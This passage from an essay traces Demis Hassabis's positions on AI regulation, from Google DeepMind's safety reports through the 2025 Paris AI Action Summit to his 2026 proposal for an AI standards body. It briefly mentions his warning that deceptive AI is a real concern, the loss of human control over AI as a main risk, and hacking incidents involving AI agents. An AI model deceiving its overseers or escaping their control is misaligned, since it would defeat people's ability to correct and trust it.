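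Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, and xAI had released none for Grok 4 by the time of the letter. Fortune described Meta's model card for Llama 4 as about as limited as Google's. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind was based in London. He wanted binding regulation, since "voluntary commitments are just not working".

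Google has since met some of the parliamentarians' demands. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access, and it again named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside assessors. Version 3.1 of the framework defines external deployment as release to anyone outside Google, which would include an "experimental" model open to the public. Google DeepMind must therefore assess such a model before releasing it, but the framework still sets no deadline for publishing the results.

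## Paris, February 2025: his response as the agenda moved from safety to action

France hosted the third AI summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Bletchley meeting had been called the AI Safety Summit, and this one was the AI Action Summit.

### How the agenda changed

The first two summits focused on the most serious risks, but the Paris programme also covered climate, income inequality and bias, according to Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast*. Much of the money went to practical projects such as Current AI, a partnership that started with $400 million to widen access to data and support open-source tools. Google was among its funders.

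On the second day US Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He also argued that restrictions would unfairly favour the leading companies, much as LeCun had argued against Hassabis in 2023. He added that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). But he said he wanted international rules, provided they encouraged the technology.

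The summit closed with the Paris statement, a non-binding declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The copy on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, including China, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Their priorities included narrowing digital divides, improving jobs and making AI environmentally sustainable. They covered safety in one short paragraph, where they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and said "we note the voluntary commitments launched there".

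That wording was weaker than an early draft, in which governments promised "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on those commitments. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, compared the two texts and found that the final one also left out the work of the AI safety institutes' network. The change mattered because the companies were due to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, which made it the obvious place for governments to check whether they had.

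The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The British government said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not go far enough on the harder questions of national security, quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The American reasons are less clear. Officials had drafted the text with input from the Biden administration, and Axios reported on the opening day that Donald Trump's new administration was unlikely to accept it. The Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, writing in *Expert Comment*, inferred from Vance's speech that Washington objected to regulation it considered excessive and wanted to protect America's lead. They also suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to the United States. If the British explanation was sincere, the two governments had almost opposite complaints, since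 Britain wanted more on security and Vance wanted less talk of safety.

### Pichai and Manyika

Two of Hassabis's senior colleagues at Google were much closer to the summit's mood. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, spoke on 10 February about a coming "golden age of innovation". "The biggest risk could be missing out," he said, according to the prepared text (Pichai, 2025, *The AI Action Summit*). He mentioned inaccurate answers, deepfakes, energy use and the effect on jobs, but not biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI.

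James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, said that global conversations about AI usually focused on "the risks and complexities and not enough on the opportunities". He believed AI could help developing countries with education, health care and climate change. His remarks appear alongside Hassabis's in EMEA Tribune's *‘Important’ to regulate AI but it’s ‘tricky’* (2025), a republished news agency report.

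Hassabis shared their enthusiasm for the benefits, and all three men worked for a company that stood to gain a lot from wider use of AI. But he spent much more of his time in Paris on the dangers. He and Pichai also wanted international rules for different reasons. Pichai argued that AI could not flourish if companies faced different rules in each country, while Hassabis worried that countries would compete with one another and cut corners on safety.

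### What Hassabis told reporters

On Sunday 9 February, the day before the summit opened, Hassabis said that regulating AI was important but hard to get right, because the technology was moving fast and nobody fully understood it. He said the rules also had to be international, which he called "tricky in the current environment".

He also answered a question about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had startled the industry the month before. He called the model impressive and probably the best work he had seen from China, but said it contained "no actual new scientific advance".

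In an interview with Axios, he said that countries racing to shut each other out of the technology could make choices that harmed humanity as a whole. He planned to spend much of his time in Paris looking for common ground. But he cited climate change to show how difficult cooperation was, and said there seemed to be less cooperation now, which "doesn't bode well."

In this remark, Hassabis was talking about international cooperation in general. Axios first published it on 10 February, before the United States and Britain had refused to sign. *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, also from Axios, repeats the quotation just before the news of the refusals, which makes it look like his verdict on them.

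In the longer article, Hassabis wanted governments, companies, academics and civil society to help make the rules, and thought people affected by a technology should have a say in how it was used. He called Google a "huge proponent" of open source, but asked how anyone could stop "bad actors" from turning general-purpose technology to harmful ends. He said the danger would grow as companies built agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Paris statement favoured open models and did not discuss this problem.

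Hassabis also said he was surprised by how little discussion there was of life after AGI, even if developers managed to make it safe. He wanted economists, philosophers and social scientists to spend more time considering what kind of world people would want. These concerns are broader than he is sometimes given credit for, and they overlap with the French agenda on jobs and inequality, though he was asking about a world with AGI while the summit mostly dealt with the AI that existed then.

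After the two governments refused to sign, he told the Guardian that concerns such as deceptive AI were not far-fetched. His company had added measures against deceptive models to its Frontier Safety Framework the week before. Anne Bouverot, who organised the summit for France, had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. She and Hassabis plainly disagreed, though he does not seem to have been answering her directly.

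### The conversation with Amodei

Hassabis gave his fullest account on 12 February, the day after Vance's speech, at an event run by The Economist, where he appeared with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Letters #314/315* (Gee, 2026) provides a transcript.

The interviewer began with timing. Amodei expected AI that could do anything a Nobel laureate could do remotely, across many fields, by 2026 or 2027. Hassabis put the chance of AGI within five years at about 50%, which still left governments little time. He was more cautious than Amodei partly because he set a harder test for AGI. He wanted a system that could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had, or could invent a game as beautiful as Go instead of only playing it well.

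The two main risks he described, misuse and loss of control, were the ones he had named before Bletchley. He wanted regulation somewhere between the American approach, which the interviewer summed up as racing ahead with few rules, and the European one, which she suggested might have too many. This was a safe answer for the head of a company that operates in both places, and he did not say which rules he would drop in Europe or add in America.

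Hassabis again wanted an equivalent of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, to monitor AI projects and distinguish the sensible ones from the reckless. He said that ideally something like the United Nations would govern the technology, but that geopolitics made this look impossible.

In 2023 he had suggested a laboratory modelled on CERN for safety research. In Paris he hoped for a "CERN for AGI", in which countries would also collaborate on the last few steps towards building the first AGI. Taken literally, this would move the most valuable part of Google DeepMind's work into an international project. He did not explain who would own the result, how the project would choose its members, or whether Google would stop its own work. It was a bigger concession than anything he had proposed before Bletchley, but he expressed it as a hope and made no offer on his company's behalf.

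#### How far he agreed that Paris was a missed opportunity

Amodei had already called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by Anthropic. He said the next one should concentrate on keeping democracies ahead, on the risks of AI and on the coming economic upheaval. He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangerous capabilities, including through outside testers. On stage he regretted that there had been less discussion of these issues in Paris than at Bletchley, and hoped later summits would take them up again.

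The interviewer asked Amodei about the declaration but did not ask Hassabis, who never called it a missed opportunity. He came closest later, when asked about DeepSeek. He said that many people, "even at the summit", still thought of AI as very important but just another technology. He believed it belonged in a different category, and he did not think everyone there had understood that.

This is a fairly serious criticism of the people in the room, since they included the ministers and officials whose cooperation he wanted. Earlier in the conversation he had said that governments needed to become more aware of what was at stake, and that this would make cooperation easier. So he agreed with Amodei that the summit had not matched the size of the problem. But he did not criticise the French organisers, the wording of the Paris statement, or the American and British refusals. Unlike Amodei,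 he did not ask governments to enforce the Seoul commitments or argue that democracies had to stay ahead of authoritarian states. That last argument gives a country a reason to race, which Hassabis was warning against.

There is no record of Hassabis commenting directly on the summit's new name or its wider agenda. One can reasonably infer from his remarks that he would have liked more time for safety, but he may have been happy with the extra subjects and disappointed only by how lightly people treated AGI.

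The two men were also asked whether they worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb. Hassabis said he worried about such scenarios all the time and did not sleep very much. He thought too much responsibility rested on the people leading the technology, so he wanted new institutions.

### Did Paris fail?

The summit's critics had a strong case on safety. Transformer, an AI policy publication, pointed out that Bengio's scientific report, commissioned at Bletchley, was presented at a side event while executives took the main stage. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the leaked draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Bengio himself wrote that, given the science, leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously and that the summit had missed the chance.

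Governments' behaviour that week supports them. OpenAI executives told Axios that leaders in private meetings were more interested in getting data centres built than in discussing safety (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*). Hersey reports that the European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive within hours of Vance's speech. The signatories did acknowledge the earlier promises, so Transformer goes too far in claiming that Paris ignored them entirely, but acknowledging promises is much less useful than checking whether they were kept.

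Others thought the wider agenda was an improvement. Tasioulas and his colleagues called it a "welcome shift" from talk of existential threats towards human rights, inclusion, sustainability and the future of work. According to the United Nations, its Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned in Paris of a world divided into AI "haves" and "have-nots". Most developing countries had not been at Bletchley. Christy Hoffman, a union leader, used the summit to draw attention to the millions of workers who could lose their jobs. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the nonprofit Partnership on AI, told Axios that the right people were there and having the right conversations, even if the official results were modest.

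The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, welcomed the change for a different reason. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, it praised Vance for rejecting Europe's precautionary approach.

The wider agenda was probably a gain, because more countries had a stake in the discussion and many of the harms they raised were already happening. But governments could have widened it without weakening the safety work. An early draft of the Paris statement included a sentence on monitoring the Seoul commitments, and the final version could easily have kept it. Even Tasioulas and his colleagues, who disliked the earlier focus on existential risk, concluded that the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation.

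### From summits to a standards body

Hassabis continued to call for international rules after Paris, though he sounded less and less hopeful. In April 2025 he told a TIME event that regulation was not much use in "only one small part of the world". In London that June he said any meaningful arrangement needed international cooperation, which was "looking quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". He also asked for "smart, adaptable regulation" that could change as new problems appeared (Geo News, *International agreement on AI 'hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief*, 2025).

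He and Amodei shared a stage again at Davos in January 2026. Hassabis called for international minimum safety standards for releasing AI systems, and said a slightly slower pace of development might be better for society. That would take coordination between companies and countries, and he did not offer to slow down alone.

At the New Delhi summit the following month, Hassabis told the BBC, in an interview republished by MyJoyOnline, that research on AI's threats was urgent and that the industry wanted "smart regulation" for "the real risks". Asked whether he could slow things down himself, he said his company was "only one player in the ecosystem". Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, was blunter than Vance had been a year earlier, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

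With the United States opposed to global rules, Hassabis turned to a plan that the United States would lead. He and other AI executives met heads of government at the G7 in June 2026, where the companies proposed setting common standards with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged the leaders to accept the offer, provided that civil society took part and the resulting standards were binding.

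On 14 July Hassabis published an essay proposing the FINRA-style standards body. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026), it would create benchmarks for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development if its tests found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis had discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and rival companies. He told Axios that the signals from the administration were "very positive" and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

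The proposal was much more practical than his hopes for a new CERN or IAEA. Most of the leading developers are American, so one American body could cover them without waiting for a treaty. Within a week, Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that support was growing.

But the proposal fits awkwardly with Hassabis's view that rules in one part of the world achieve little. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why companies elsewhere would submit to American approval, and noted that China had called for a global organisation open to all countries. Chinese developers were the most obvious gap in the proposal. The edition of Kahn's newsletter that discussed it also covered Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot that had surprised the industry.

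On 17 September 2026, Hassabis joined about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers at Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles asked for reassurance that humanity would not lose control of its destiny. Hassabis said AGI was a few years away. According to *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026), the participants discussed a shared set of principles, but the executives made no public commitments.

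At Ireland's International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October, he described that year's hacking incidents involving AI agents as "early warning shots". He said current systems were not yet powerful enough to do major damage, but worse incidents could follow within a year or two unless companies and governments improved security. The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for new laws at the same event and told the industry to get over its aversion to regulation. Hassabis asked for a balance between regulation and opportunity, according to The Irish Times, much as he had in Paris.

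Hassabis's actions suggest that he now uses summits mainly to warn people and win support, and looks to the standards body for actual oversight, though he has not said that he has given up on summits. His forecasts help explain the change. By October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years, according to Dobler's *Hassabis rückt seine AGI-Prognose auf zwei bis drei Jahre vor* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. At one AI summit a year, governments would have time for only two or three more before AGI arrives.
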